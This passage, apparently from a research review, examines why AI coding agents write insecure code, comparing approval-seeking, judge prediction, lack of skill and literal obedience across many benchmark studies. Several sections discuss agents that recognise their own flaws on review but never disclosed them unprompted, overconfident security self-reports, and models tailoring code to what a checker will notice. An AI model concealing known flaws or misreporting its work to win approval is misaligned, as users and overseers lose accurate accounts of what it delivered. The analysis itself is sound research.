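A model may also copy code that lacks a security check because it seeks approval and expects no objection to a familiar pattern. A reviewer who knows the project may approve such a pattern quickly and question an unfamiliar one, and some training rewards code for following conventions. Sun and colleagues did not vary who would review the code, so their results cannot distinguish approval-seeking from copying by habit.

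Existing code can also be evidence about what a program needs. If the code for another smart card extends a path without checking its length, a competent programmer might infer that paths in this project are always short enough. That inference was wrong in the OpenSC task, and Sun and colleagues had confirmed that the project contained enough information to show this. But the agent would have had to doubt the existing code before looking for that information. A warning to be careful should encourage that doubt, and in the C and C++ tasks it narrowed the gap for every agent.

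Remembering the original project seems to have done little to prevent the flaw. GLM 5.3's written reasoning mentioned recalling the project's original code in 64% of its attempts at these tasks, although the researchers couldn't establish which version it was recalling. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its attempts but failed because it had no network access. Both models still wrote the flaw much more often when the surrounding code contained it.

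## The view that models are not able to write secure code

When GPT-5.6 Sol copied the unchecked path extension in OpenSC, it may have failed to recognise that the code needed a check. On this view, hidden flaws are ordinary mistakes that models make because security is difficult, and models would make them even if every judge could see the flaws.

### Why security is harder than function

A functional test runs a program on a few chosen inputs, but security has to hold for every input an attacker could send. If $A$ is the set of those inputs, a program $P$ is secure only if

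$$\text{for every } x \in A,\ P(x) \text{ does nothing that its owner forbids.}$$

A single bad input is enough to break this condition. *Broken by Default* found an example in models' C code, an unchecked multiplication. To reserve memory for `n` whole numbers of four bytes each, all seven models wrote code such as `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`. If the program calculates the size with 32 bits, $n = 2^{30}+1$ gives a size of 4 bytes. The program then reserves room for one number but writes more than a billion. The code would pass any test with a list of ordinary length.

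An agent also gets little help in finding such a mistake. A failed functional test produces an error message that the agent can work from, whereas a missing safeguard usually produces no error. Security scanners may miss it too. For 90 programs in *Broken by Default*, a constraint solver called Z3 found a concrete input that triggers the flaw. Six widely used scanners together flagged only two of the 90.

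Even a highly skilled model may fail to make a large program secure, because each safeguard the program needs is another chance for a mistake. If a program needs 20 safeguards and the model gets each one right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the whole program is secure with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. A model could therefore get nearly every safeguard right while most of its programs were still insecure. In a real project, some safeguards also depend on code in other files, which makes them harder to get right.

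The most direct evidence that models lack the ability comes from failed repairs. Siddiq and colleagues took programs that probably had security flaws, gave them back to the models that had written them, and asked for fixes that kept the programs working. After up to three attempts, GPT-4o-mini had repaired 1.0% of its programs, Gemini-2.0-Flash none, and Qwen3-Coder-Next 2.4%. None of the models repaired any flaw that required replacing a dangerous function with a safe one. They usually kept the function and added superficial checks around it.

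But the instruction to keep the programs working caused some of these failures. When explicitly allowed to make changes that break compatibility, GPT-4o-mini removed 35% of the flaws that required a replacement and Gemini-2.0-Flash removed 42%. The repaired programs were rarely both secure and working (4.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 0% for Gemini-2.0-Flash). The tests were strict, and in a related experiment GPT-4o-mini's repairs often failed because of a missing line break at the end of the output. All three models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

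### Finding the flaw when asked

Models often find the flaws in code they have just written. If they wrote those flaws only because they did not understand them, they should fail to find them. Sun and colleagues tested this with agents running GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, using the C and C++ tasks in which similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. Whenever an agent had written the target flaw, the researchers continued the conversation by asking, "Review the implementation you just wrote. Does it contain any bugs?"

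The researchers read the answers themselves and counted only those that identified the specific flaw, not those that gave a general warning or found a different bug. Claude Opus 5.5 found the flaw in 64.2% of its reviews, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and GPT-6 Astra in 75.8%, an average of 69.9%. The reviewed programs came from only 60 attempts per agent, so the differences between agents amount to a few programs.

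*Broken by Default* reports a similar experiment with older models. Each model reviewed its own programs for security vulnerabilities, and Z3 had confirmed a flaw in every program. The models recognised 70 of the 89 programs (78.7%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its programs, while GPT-4o flagged 12 of its 18.

| | Sun and colleagues | *Broken by Default* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | three from 2026 | five older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
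| The model looked for | bugs | security vulnerabilities |
| What counted as a success | naming the target flaw | identifying the code as vulnerable |
| Flawed programs recognised | 69.9% | 78.7% |
| Secure programs reviewed | none | none |

The older models in *Broken by Default* had an easier task because the request specified what kind of problem to look for, so their higher figure does not mean that they were better reviewers. Dominik Blain and Maxime Noiseux, who wrote the paper, also founded Cobalt AI, the company behind the tool that detected the flaws. They have a commercial interest in showing that neither models nor rival scanners can replace that tool. This is a reason for caution about their comparison with other tools, but it matters less for the recognition rate, since a high rate does not obviously help sell a detection tool.

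Finding a flaw is also a different skill from writing the safe version. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) tested both skills on C, C++ and C# code from developers' real conversations with ChatGPT. They had confirmed 56 flaws, some in the developers' code and some in ChatGPT's. In the prompt, they told the models that they "must find security issues" and asked for corrected code.

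GPT-4.1 found 46 of the flaws and repaired 42, GPT-5 found and repaired 44, and Claude Opus 4.1 found 45 and repaired 43. The near-total failure that Siddiq and colleagues observed is therefore not typical of stronger models. However, Belozerov and colleagues judged the repairs by reading and scanning them rather than by running attacks. Static scanners had also selected the flaws, so the sample probably lacks subtler ones.

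*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) notes that tools built on language models increasingly find previously unknown vulnerabilities, even in code that has already been heavily reviewed by experts or tested with automated attacks. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models have a general inability to reason about hostile input.

Sun and colleagues' agents still missed the flaw in about 30% of reviews. In these cases the agents plausibly lacked the ability to find it, since they were looking for bugs and had the finished code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) also warns that a model family's blind spots in writing and reviewing code may overlap.

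### False alarms and leading questions

A reviewer that called every program vulnerable would recognise 100% of flawed programs. To show that a model can tell flawed code from secure code, researchers also need to measure how often it wrongly flags secure programs, and neither study did. Sun and colleagues had many secure programs from the same tasks but asked for reviews only of the flawed ones.

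Other tests suggest that false alarms are common. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which argues for specialised security models, found that general models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of secure functions. Suppose that half of the programs tested are flawed and a model flags 79% of the flawed ones. If it also flags 15% of the secure ones, about 84% of its alarms are correct. If it flags 46% of the secure ones, about 63% of its alarms are correct.

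The problem is worse for small models. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, gave five open models real Python functions from before and after a security fix. The models gave the same written verdict on both versions in 72–97% of cases and were right about both in only 1–13%. A model that usually called code flawed could have scored well on a test that used only the flawed versions.

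Sun and colleagues' figure is less exposed to this problem because a model had to name the right flaw. *Broken by Default* describes no such requirement, so correct verdicts with mistaken reasons may have counted. Such verdicts are common. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), fewer than 30% of models' responses reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and the repaired version of the same code. But a model could still name the right flaw by luck if it listed many suspected bugs.

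Asking for a review also gives the model information. A developer who asks whether finished code has any bugs may have a reason to suspect one, so a model may be more inclined to report one. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged correct code to be faulty when checking it against its requirements. A question about security gives the model more information, because it names the type of problem. Belozerov and colleagues' prompt presupposed that the code was insecure.

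To test whether a model recognizes a flaw or is only reacting to a question that implies one, researchers could ask it the same question about flawed and secure programs in random order. Until someone does this with agents' own code, 69.9% is best read as the share of flaws the agents could point out when prompted, not as a measure of how well they distinguish secure code from insecure code.

### Knowing on review and knowing while writing

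Suppose that false alarms turned out to be rare. A model that finds its own flaw on review would then have the relevant knowledge, but it might not have used that knowledge while writing. Three situations are possible:

- The model lacks the knowledge and would miss the flaw on review too.
- The model has the knowledge, but nothing brings it to bear while it writes.
- The model registers the flaw while it writes and delivers the code anyway.

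When a model recognizes a flaw on review, that counts only against the explanation that it lacks the relevant security knowledge. *Broken by Default* concludes that the problem "is not a lack of security knowledge" but a failure to apply it unprompted. Sun and colleagues call the gap a misalignment between knowledge and behaviour. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they fit a model that never thought about the flaw as well as one that ignored it.

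Reviewing code is easier than writing it in several ways. The reviewer examines one finished program, while the writer has to choose among many possible programs and make the chosen one work. The need for a check may become clear only from later code, which the reviewer can already see. A review also adds computation devoted entirely to finding problems. People, too, often catch mistakes on rereading that they didn't notice while writing.

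A small change to a request can cause a model that is able to write secure code to write insecure code instead. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, altered characters or words in coding requests and tested whether the resulting programs worked and were secure. In one task, DeepSeek-Coder had to write a program that unpacks an archive into a given folder. With the original request, its program checked that no file would land outside the folder. When the researchers replaced the comma in "otherwise," with a capital V, the model left out the check.

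Random variation cannot explain the difference, because the researchers set the temperature to zero and repeated runs of the same request almost always gave the same result. DeepSeek-Coder evidently knew how to write the check. Approval-seeking is not a natural explanation either, because a typo gives the model no information about who will judge the code. The model's skill seems to have been unreliable. Some alterations even led a model to add a safeguard it had previously left out.

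Sternfeld and colleagues also studied the models' hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes a request and that shape what it writes. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the hidden state at the end of the request whether the program would both work and be secure. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing. The average AUC was 0.753 for flaws in handling input and 0.674 for flaws that depend on one setting, such as the choice of a weak algorithm.

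The difference makes sense if a model settles the overall structure of a program early and chooses individual settings as it reaches them. But a hidden state can predict a flaw even if the model doesn't represent the flaw as dangerous, because the hidden state helps determine what the model writes and so contains information about the code to come.

Wiryadi's probes come closer to measuring recognition, because they read the hidden states of a model that is examining finished code. For types of flaw absent from their training data, the probes gave the vulnerable version a higher risk score than its repaired version in 61–67% of cases. The models therefore held some information about security that did not appear in their written verdicts. The signal was weak, though, and the probes had learned from labelled examples which patterns to detect. There is no evidence that the models used this information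 when they wrote code.

*SecReason* (2026) describes a system that can help test whether models write insecure code mainly because they don't use what they know. Models that reason before answering often draft code in their reasoning. The system interrupts the model to check these drafts against security rules, so that the model can repair flaws before it delivers the code. On tasks where unassisted models tended to write vulnerabilities, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from below 15% to between 73% and 98%.

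The models could usually write the secure version once the system had caught the flaw. This suggests that noticing the problem was harder for them than fixing it. It does not prove that they already had all the knowledge they needed, because a rule that identifies a flaw also supplies part of that knowledge. The earlier SecureVibe result also suggests that noticing was the harder part, since a model there benefited much more from a description of concrete attacks than from the name of a type of flaw.

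Some flaws in Sun and colleagues' tasks also can't be due to a fixed lack of ability. The security reminder helped GPT-5.6 Sol avoid them in insecure projects, even though the reminder contained no safe example or description of what was wrong, so the agent must already have had the skill to avoid them.

Sun and colleagues also asked agents, in a separate copy of the conversation, why they had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the agents said they had followed other code, which had a similar flaw. Explanations given afterwards may not describe what happened during writing, because an agent can reconstruct a plausible reason from the files it opened. These explanations are consistent with the experiment, though, in which changing those files changed how often agents wrote the flaw. Nothing in them suggests that the agents had noticed the danger at the time.

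### Confidence in insecure code

If a model can tell when its code is insecure, it should report lower confidence in insecure programs. Siddiq and colleagues tested this on 36,000 programs that three models wrote for 100 security-related Python tasks. After each program, they asked the model in a separate request for the probability that its code was secure. They then ran functional tests and attacks on the programs.

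They wanted to know whether the models were well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the programs given 80% confidence should be secure. To measure this, they sorted the programs into groups with similar confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\lvert a_i - c_i\rvert,$$

where $N$ is the total number of programs, $n_i$ the number in group $i$, $a_i$ the share of that group that is secure, and $c_i$ the group's average confidence.

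For example, a model might write ten programs. It gives five of them 90% confidence, and two of these are secure (40%). It gives the other five 60% confidence, and one is secure (20%). The gap between confidence and the share of secure programs is 0.5 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. Each group contains half of the programs, so the error is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.45$. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

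GPT-4o-mini did about as badly as this invented model. The table below gives average confidence, calculated from the other figures in the paper, and calibration error for three sets of programs. The last column comes from a different task, repairing a known vulnerability in a real project, and counts only patches that still let the project build.

| Model | Average confidence | Working and secure | Error, all programs | Error, working programs | Error, project repairs |
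|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 14% | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 40% | 17% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 47% | 6% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

All three models were overconfident, but the error for all programs overstates by how much. The models were told to assume that the code passed its functional tests, while the scoring counted every program that failed them as insecure. The error for working programs is a fairer measure, and it is 31–39% lower but still substantial. The larger errors on project repairs fit the idea that security is harder to judge when it depends on several files.

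High confidence was a poor guide to which programs were secure. About 33% of all GPT-4o-mini's programs were insecure and had confidence above 80%. The paper's discussion mistakenly gives this figure as the share of high-confidence programs that were insecure. Only 14% of all the model's programs were secure, so at least 70% of the high-confidence ones were insecure or broken.

This overconfidence suggests that models lack the ability to write secure code, rather than that they knowingly deliver flawed code, because a model that believed its code was safe would not be knowingly hiding a flaw. But approval-seeking could also produce the overconfidence, since people may prefer confident answers and training on their ratings could inflate a model's stated confidence. Siddiq and colleagues did not vary the training, so their results cannot distinguish approval-seeking from lack of ability.

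Calibration also does not show whether a model can pick out its flawed programs. If 14% of programs were secure, a model that gave every program a 14% chance of being secure would have almost no calibration error, but its answers would not help anyone choose which programs to check. The wording of the request may also matter. Models found most of their flaws when asked to look for vulnerabilities, but gave insecure code high probabilities when asked how likely it was to be secure. These results come from different models and programs, so the contrast is only suggestive.

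### Warnings nobody asked for

A warning that nobody asked for is better evidence of what a model knew when it delivered its code, because no review question could have prompted it. Sun and colleagues checked whether agents mentioned the target flaw in their final message after finishing a task. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

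GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in about three-quarters of its reviews but had not warned of it in any of its final messages. This looks like concealment only if the agent had noticed the flaw before it was asked. If the review question led it to look, it had nothing to disclose earlier. *Broken by Default* cannot help settle this, because the models in that study were instructed to produce code without additional commentary.

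Models also don't reliably warn about flaws in code they didn't write. Belozerov and colleagues describe an earlier study by Sajadi and colleagues, who gave Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3 vulnerable code from the programming site Stack Overflow. None of the models consistently warned about the flaws unless the prompt mentioned security. The models had no mistakes of their own to hide, so inattention to security is a simpler explanation for the missing warnings than concealment.

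Some models label their own code as insecure. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave 81 Python requests to seven assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini. In some programs, the model added a comment such as "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" The researchers do not say how often this happened, and the assistants are now dated.

Code comments that point out a security flaw count against concealment, since a model trying to hide the flaw would not mention it. The comments could still reflect a milder form of approval-seeking. A comment takes much less work to write than a safeguard and may reassure a reader, so a judge might reward it. The model may also be imitating tutorials, which often contain such comments.

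The most common problem in the study was web applications that start in debug mode, which can let a visitor run code on the server. Some of these programs contained the line `app.run(debug=True)` followed by a comment to set `debug=False` for production. A model writes from left to right, so the comment does not prove that it had identified the danger when it wrote `True`. But lack of ability cannot explain this flaw, because the comment gives the safe setting and `False` is no harder to write than `True`.

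## The view that models do what was asked, and security was not

Debug mode is useful while a programmer is building a web application and becomes dangerous only once strangers can reach the application. If a user asks for an application without saying where it will run, a model that turns debug mode on has arguably done what the user asked. On this view, many hidden flaws arise because the user described what the program should do without mentioning attackers, and the model wrote a program that fit that description.

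### Why the request could explain the flaws

Most of the tests described so far deliberately leave security out of the request. Veracode's tests do this, as do those by Chen, Huang and colleagues. Sun and colleagues added a security reminder to only some of their requests. If a model does only what people ask, these tests will find flaws no matter how skilled the model is.

Real users seldom ask for security either. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, of which 82,843 contained code. An automatic classifier sorted the English requests by purpose and labelled only 21 opening requests as about secure coding, compared with thousands about writing code or fixing bugs. A scanner flagged ChatGPT's code in 1,214 English conversations, but only six of the users' follow-up messages in those conversations concerned security.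 The classifier surely made mistakes, but security requests would still be rare unless it missed a great many of them.

*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that agents do only what they are asked. Ong and Vikati had Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) build the same web application over 12 sessions, and ran 33 tests on each result. Twenty-five tests covered requirements from the prompts, many of which concerned security, such as rejecting visitors without a valid login token. The other eight covered protections that the prompts had not requested.

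When the application used FastAPI, a Python web framework, Claude Code passed 96% of the tests for requested features and Codex passed 92%. Across all sessions, Claude Code passed only 41.7% of the tests for unrequested protections and Codex passed only 39.6%. The application limited repeated login attempts in none of the sessions and rejected the password `a` in only three.

There are also good reasons not to add safeguards unasked. They take time, as Kabanov's security reviews showed, and can make programs longer. In BaxBench, the web application benchmark, secure solutions were about 5% longer than insecure ones on average, and 15% longer when the task was to build a calculator. The quickest way to evaluate a sum that a visitor has typed is to run it as code, but that lets the visitor run any other code on the server, so a safe calculator has to check the input first.

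A check can also reject input that the user wanted to allow. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task in which a function stores values for HTTP headers, the lines of information that accompany a web page. An attacker who puts a line break in a value can add headers of their own. Qwen3-Coder-30B left out the check for line breaks in all five attempts.

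The researchers then added a general security instruction and descriptions of possibly relevant weaknesses. The model now checked for line breaks, but in four of five attempts its function also rejected ordinary language lists such as `en-US, en; q=0.9`. Adding a protection that the original request didn't mention had broken a feature the user asked for. A model that prioritizes the stated request has a reason to avoid that risk.

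### What an engineer would take for granted

The usual reply is that no request lists every requirement. Someone who asks for a login page doesn't add that strangers should be unable to log in as other people, but a competent engineer treats this as part of the job. BaxBench tests server programs partly because their need for security is self-evident.

Models also do many things that nobody explicitly requests. In every session of Ong and Vikati's test, the agents handled negative page numbers sensibly, avoided revealing which e-mail addresses had accounts, and blocked file names that lead outside the permitted directory. The last two are security protections. The agents therefore added some safeguards every time and never added others, although the prompts mentioned none of them. Strictly literal obedience cannot explain this difference, but habit could if some protections are routine in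 the code that models learned from and others are not.

The low scores on unrequested protections also depend on what the researchers chose to test. Three of the eight tests looked for security headers, which tell a browser to block certain attacks, and no session set any of them. An engineer might reasonably expect other software in front of the application to set these headers or limit login attempts, but accepting a one-letter password is harder to defend.

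Literal obedience also doesn't explain flaws that a model could avoid with no extra work, such as the query built by joining strings in `find_user`. The view more plausibly explains why a model leaves out a permission check, which takes extra work, than why it chooses the unsafe one of two equally easy ways to write a query.

The engineer in this reply is also somewhat idealized, since people too leave out security when nobody asks for it, like the students who stored passwords as plain text. But the customer may still be unhappy with the result, and a model can aim at the wrong thing even if many programmers make the same mistake.

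### Three levels of reminder in BaxBench

If models write flaws because nobody asked for security, asking should remove them. BaxBench's creators tested this in 2025. The benchmark has 392 tasks, made by combining 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. The researchers compared three prompts:

- **No reminder.** The model receives only a description of the application.
- **A general reminder.** The researchers also tell the model to follow security best practices.
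- **A specific reminder.** The researchers name the vulnerabilities that the application is prone to and tell the model how to avoid them. Developers could rarely write such a prompt, because they would need to foresee every danger.

The table gives results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 351 of the tasks. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Secure among working |
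|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 53.6% | 32.9% | 20.7% | 61% |
| General reminder | 45.5% | 34.5% | 11.0% | 76% |
| Specific reminder | 41.0% | 35.4% | 5.6% | 86% |

The reminders hardly increased the share of programs that were both working and secure. But a flaw is hidden only if the program works, and the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell by about half with the general reminder and halved again with the specific one.

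Comparing the two reminders helps to separate not being asked from not seeing the danger. With the general reminder, the model has been asked for secure code but still has to work out what could go wrong. If it then writes a flaw that it avoids with the specific reminder, it had overlooked the danger or did not know the defence. If the flaw remains even with the specific reminder, the model could not or did not apply the advice. Of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's original 20.7%, roughly half went away when the researchers asked for security, a quarter went away when they named the dangers, and a quarter remained.

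These shares are only approximate, because the number of working but insecure programs fell mostly because more programs failed to work, not because more were secure. With the specific reminder, the share of programs that worked was 12.6 percentage points lower than with no reminder, while the share that were both working and secure was only 2.5 points higher. The model evidently tried to add safeguards and often broke the program in doing so, which suggests limited skill more than indifference to security.

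The results varied by model and by application. With just the general reminder, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, wrote considerably more programs that both worked and were secure. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which do not reason first, improved little on that measure. For some applications, such as a forum, a reminder turned mostly insecure output into mostly secure output. The models must already have been able to write these programs securely, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation for the insecure versions.

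### Security gained and function lost

Al Mamun and Uddin tested a much newer agent in October 2026. They gave 48 short programming tasks in five languages to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and ran five sessions per task with each of two prompts. In one prompt, they asked the agent to verify that its code compiled and behaved as specified. In the other, they asked for code that was functional and secure, without naming any type of flaw.

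| Prompt | Working | Secure | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify that the code works | 94.2% | 87.1% | 86.7% |
| Write functional and secure code | 88.8% | 91.2% | 87.9% |

Asking for security seems to bring little overall benefit here. The share of programs that were secure rose by about four percentage points, the share that worked fell by more than five, and the share that did both barely changed. Al Mamun and Uddin conclude that a general security instruction involves a trade-off between security and function.

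The effect on hidden flaws was much larger. Out of 240 sessions with each prompt, the number that produced a working but insecure program fell from 18 to 2. Nearly all the code that still failed the security tests also failed the functional ones, so a user would probably have noticed that something was wrong. But the number of sessions that produced broken code rose from 14 to 27.

Some of that loss of function may be unrelated to security. Only the first prompt told the agent to verify its work, and an agent without that instruction may test less. A cleaner comparison would have kept the instruction in both prompts and added only the request for security to the second.

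The trade-off is also avoidable, at least on short tasks. Al Mamun and Uddin's system, SecGent, searches MITRE's catalogue for weaknesses relevant to the task and tests the code for both function and security. With the same model and tasks, 93.3% of its programs worked and were secure. SecGent differs from Claude Code in several ways, so this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from naming the relevant weaknesses.

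### A reminder that changed little

Some reminders about security have almost no effect. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux tested instructions to apply security best practices, guard against integer overflow and write production-ready code. They gave five older models 50 requests, first without these instructions and then with them. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%.

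| Model | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% |
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% |

The average change was 10 programs out of 250, and Llama's apparent decline was a single program. Blain and Noiseux describe the improvement as noise and argue that the flaws are habits from training that instructions do not change.

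Flaws in login and cryptography code became somewhat less common. Memory flaws did not, even though most were integer overflows, the one danger the reminder mentioned. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models leave out safeguards because nobody asks for them, since these models were asked and still left out the check.

The test may overstate how many flaws remained after the reminder. Blain and Noiseux's tool treats programs as if they calculated memory sizes with 32 bits, but most modern computers use 64, which makes an ordinary 32-bit count too small to cause this overflow. Some of the remaining flaws would therefore be harmless on most machines. The researchers also didn't check whether the programs worked, so their results can't be used to tell whether the reminder made the programs work less well.

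### Why the effects differ

The results differ partly because models respond differently to the same help. Al Mamun and Uddin also ran 119 tasks on five models without an agent, once with the task alone and once with the addition of a general security instruction and five catalogue entries that a simple search had matched to the task. The columns for insecure programs are calculated from their other figures.

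| Model | Working, task only | Working, with security help | Working but insecure, task only | Working but insecure, with security help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 70.9% | 71.3% | 21.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74.1% | 73.9% | 20.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 70.4% | 67.4% | 21.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 76.5% | 65.4% | 21.9% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.7% | 89.6% | 3.5% | 3.0% |

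The four open models started with almost the same rate of hidden flaws. When reminded about security, Gemma and GPT-OSS avoided most of them, and their programs worked as often as before. Qwen3-Coder also avoided most of them but wrote many more broken programs, and Qwen2.5-Coder kept most of its flaws. If a missing request were the whole explanation, the open models should have responded more similarly. Sonnet 5.5 had few hidden flaws on these tasks, so no reminder could have helped it much.

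Whether a reminder about security helps also depends on the type of flaw. It is most likely to help when the defence is standard and the danger is easy to recognise, as with password storage. It helps less when the model has to work out which unusual input would break this particular program. If the defence is difficult to write, the model can respond to a reminder by replacing a hidden flaw with a visible bug.

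The wording of a request also matters, though perhaps only a little. Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave five newer models 1,126 real requests from the ChatGPT conversations, each worded in four ways. One wording stayed close to the original, another told the model to act as a security researcher, a third said that the code had a security issue, and a fourth listed the problems a scanner had found in ChatGPT's old answer. The wording had a small effect on which types of flaw the models wrote (Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.12). Most models wrote the least severe flaws when given the list of problems, while the researcher role did not reliably help.

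But the study's severity score is an average per flaw, so a prompt that halved the number of flaws and left the mix unchanged would get the same score. The study therefore shows that detailed information changes the kinds of flaw a model writes, but it doesn't show how much a reminder reduces the total.

How effective a security reminder looks can depend on the measure used. In BaxBench, a general reminder given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks nearly useless for producing programs that both work and are secure, but quite effective for avoiding hidden flaws.

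### Three changes in one sentence

Even when a reminder clearly works, the reason is uncertain, because a sentence such as "make sure the code is secure" does three things at once. It states a wish that the request left out. It suggests that the user cares about security and may check for it. It also points the model to hostile input that it might not have considered.

| What the reminder adds | Why flaws could become rarer | Explanation this fits |
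|---|---|---|
| A wish | Security is now part of the request | Security not requested |
| A sign that someone may check | A flaw is more likely to lower the model's rating | Approval-seeking |
| A hint | The model looks for dangers it would have missed | Partial lack of ability |

Under the rule that a safeguard is worth adding only if $dL > c$, a sign that the code will be checked could change what a model writes. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of detection was too low to make a permission check worth adding. If a reminder leads a model that predicts its judge to expect a 10% chance instead, the permission check becomes worth adding. The model would also add it if it were obeying the wish for secure code, or if the word "secure" made it consider who might open the page.

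Imitation can also explain the improvement. Code that follows a discussion of security is probably more careful than average, so a model that writes the most likely continuation of a text should write safer code after a reminder. A drop in flaws is therefore weak evidence for any one of the four explanations, although people often treat asking for security as a test of whether the model was merely following instructions.

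The extra improvement from a specific reminder is easier to interpret. BaxBench's general reminder already expresses the wish for secure code and suggests that someone may check, so the specific one mainly adds information. The extra improvement therefore suggests that the model had not recognised some dangers or did not know how to handle them. Information may not explain all of it, though, because a detailed list of vulnerabilities also makes the wish more precise and may suggest a stricter inspection.

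A security reminder can be more revealing when it fails than when it works. If a user asks for a particular safeguard and the model leaves it out, a missing request can't explain the omission, and a model trying to satisfy its judge would have had a strong reason to include it. Ong and Vikati told their agents to reject every upload except CSV and JSON files. Claude Code's application still accepted `.exe` files in two of three sessions when it was built with Next.js, a framework that leaves more of this work to the programmer. A mistake in carrying out the instruction explains this better than a literal reading of it.

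## Whether flaws depend on who asks and who will check

Judge prediction is the version of approval-seeking in which a model adapts to what its reader will notice. If it causes the flaws, a beginner should get more of them than a security engineer. If the cause is trained neglect, lack of ability or a prompt that didn't ask for security, both should get the same code.

A model told that it is helping a beginner might imitate tutorials, which often leave security out. Extra flaws for beginners would therefore fit both imitation and judge prediction, but a careful experiment that found no difference would be hard to reconcile with judge prediction.

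### Stating the developer's experience

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, came closest to running that experiment. They gave two models 1,055 programming puzzles, with a short description of the developer the model was assisting. The 18 descriptions combined three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience (a junior developer with one year and a senior developer with seven). A nineteenth version of the prompt had no description.

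The static analyser Bandit flagged 916 security issues in 16,117 usable answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It flagged between 34 and 71 issues for each description, and 48 for the prompt without a description. Gupta and colleagues saw no systematic pattern. Bandit flagged only 40 issues in about 20,000 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This is weak evidence against judge prediction, because the test could hardly have detected an effect. The puzzles are like those in programming contests, where a program reads input, computes an answer and prints it. Such a program has no passwords, database or visitors, so it has few safeguards to leave out. Bandit rated 908 of the 916 issues as low severity, a category that includes harmless habits such as using `assert` statements. Gupta and colleagues also don't report a significance test for these counts or separate totals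 for junior and senior developers.

The counts are also somewhat uneven. If the issues had been spread at random across the 19 versions of the prompt, each version would have had about 48, give or take 7. The highest count was 71, which is unusually high even for the largest of 19. One description may have caused more warnings, or a few programs may have contained several warnings each. Either way, we can't conclude much about experience without knowing which description had the highest count.

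The descriptions did affect the models in other ways. Gemini referred to the developer's experience in 53% of its responses, including its written reasoning. Averaged over the descriptions, it solved 2.2 percentage points fewer puzzles for juniors, and 1.1 points fewer for seniors, than it did with no description. Its code for juniors was also harder to maintain according to a standard index, perhaps because the programs were longer and more explanatory. A stated level of skill can therefore change the code a model writes, but nobody seems to have tested whether it changes the security of code that needs safeguards.

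### Requests that sound expert or inexperienced

Researchers have also varied how skilled the requester sounds. For *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025), Wang, Zhong and colleagues wrote four versions of each of 165 Python tasks, ranging from an expert engineer's precise request to a novice's vague one. No version mentioned security. Ten models wrote the programs, and the researchers counted flaws only in programs that worked.

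| Type of flaw | Expert's request | Novice's request |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 49.8% |
| Handling of errors and unusual conditions | 23.1% | 58.6% |
| Protection mechanisms, such as cryptography | 31.9% | 38.0% |
| Injection and similar flaws | 31.3% | 30.8% |
| Calculation errors | 4.8% | 4.4% |

The first row looks like a success for judge prediction. But the novice's requests also left out information and sometimes contradicted themselves, so the models had to guess who should be allowed to do what. A novice is also unlikely to notice an SQL injection, so a model that took advantage of the novice's ignorance should have written more injection flaws too. Missing information explains the pattern better. Who may see a record depends on the application, whereas the safe way to build a query is the same however vague the request is. (The exact numbers deserve some caution,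 since the paper still has placeholder values for one of its reliability checks.)

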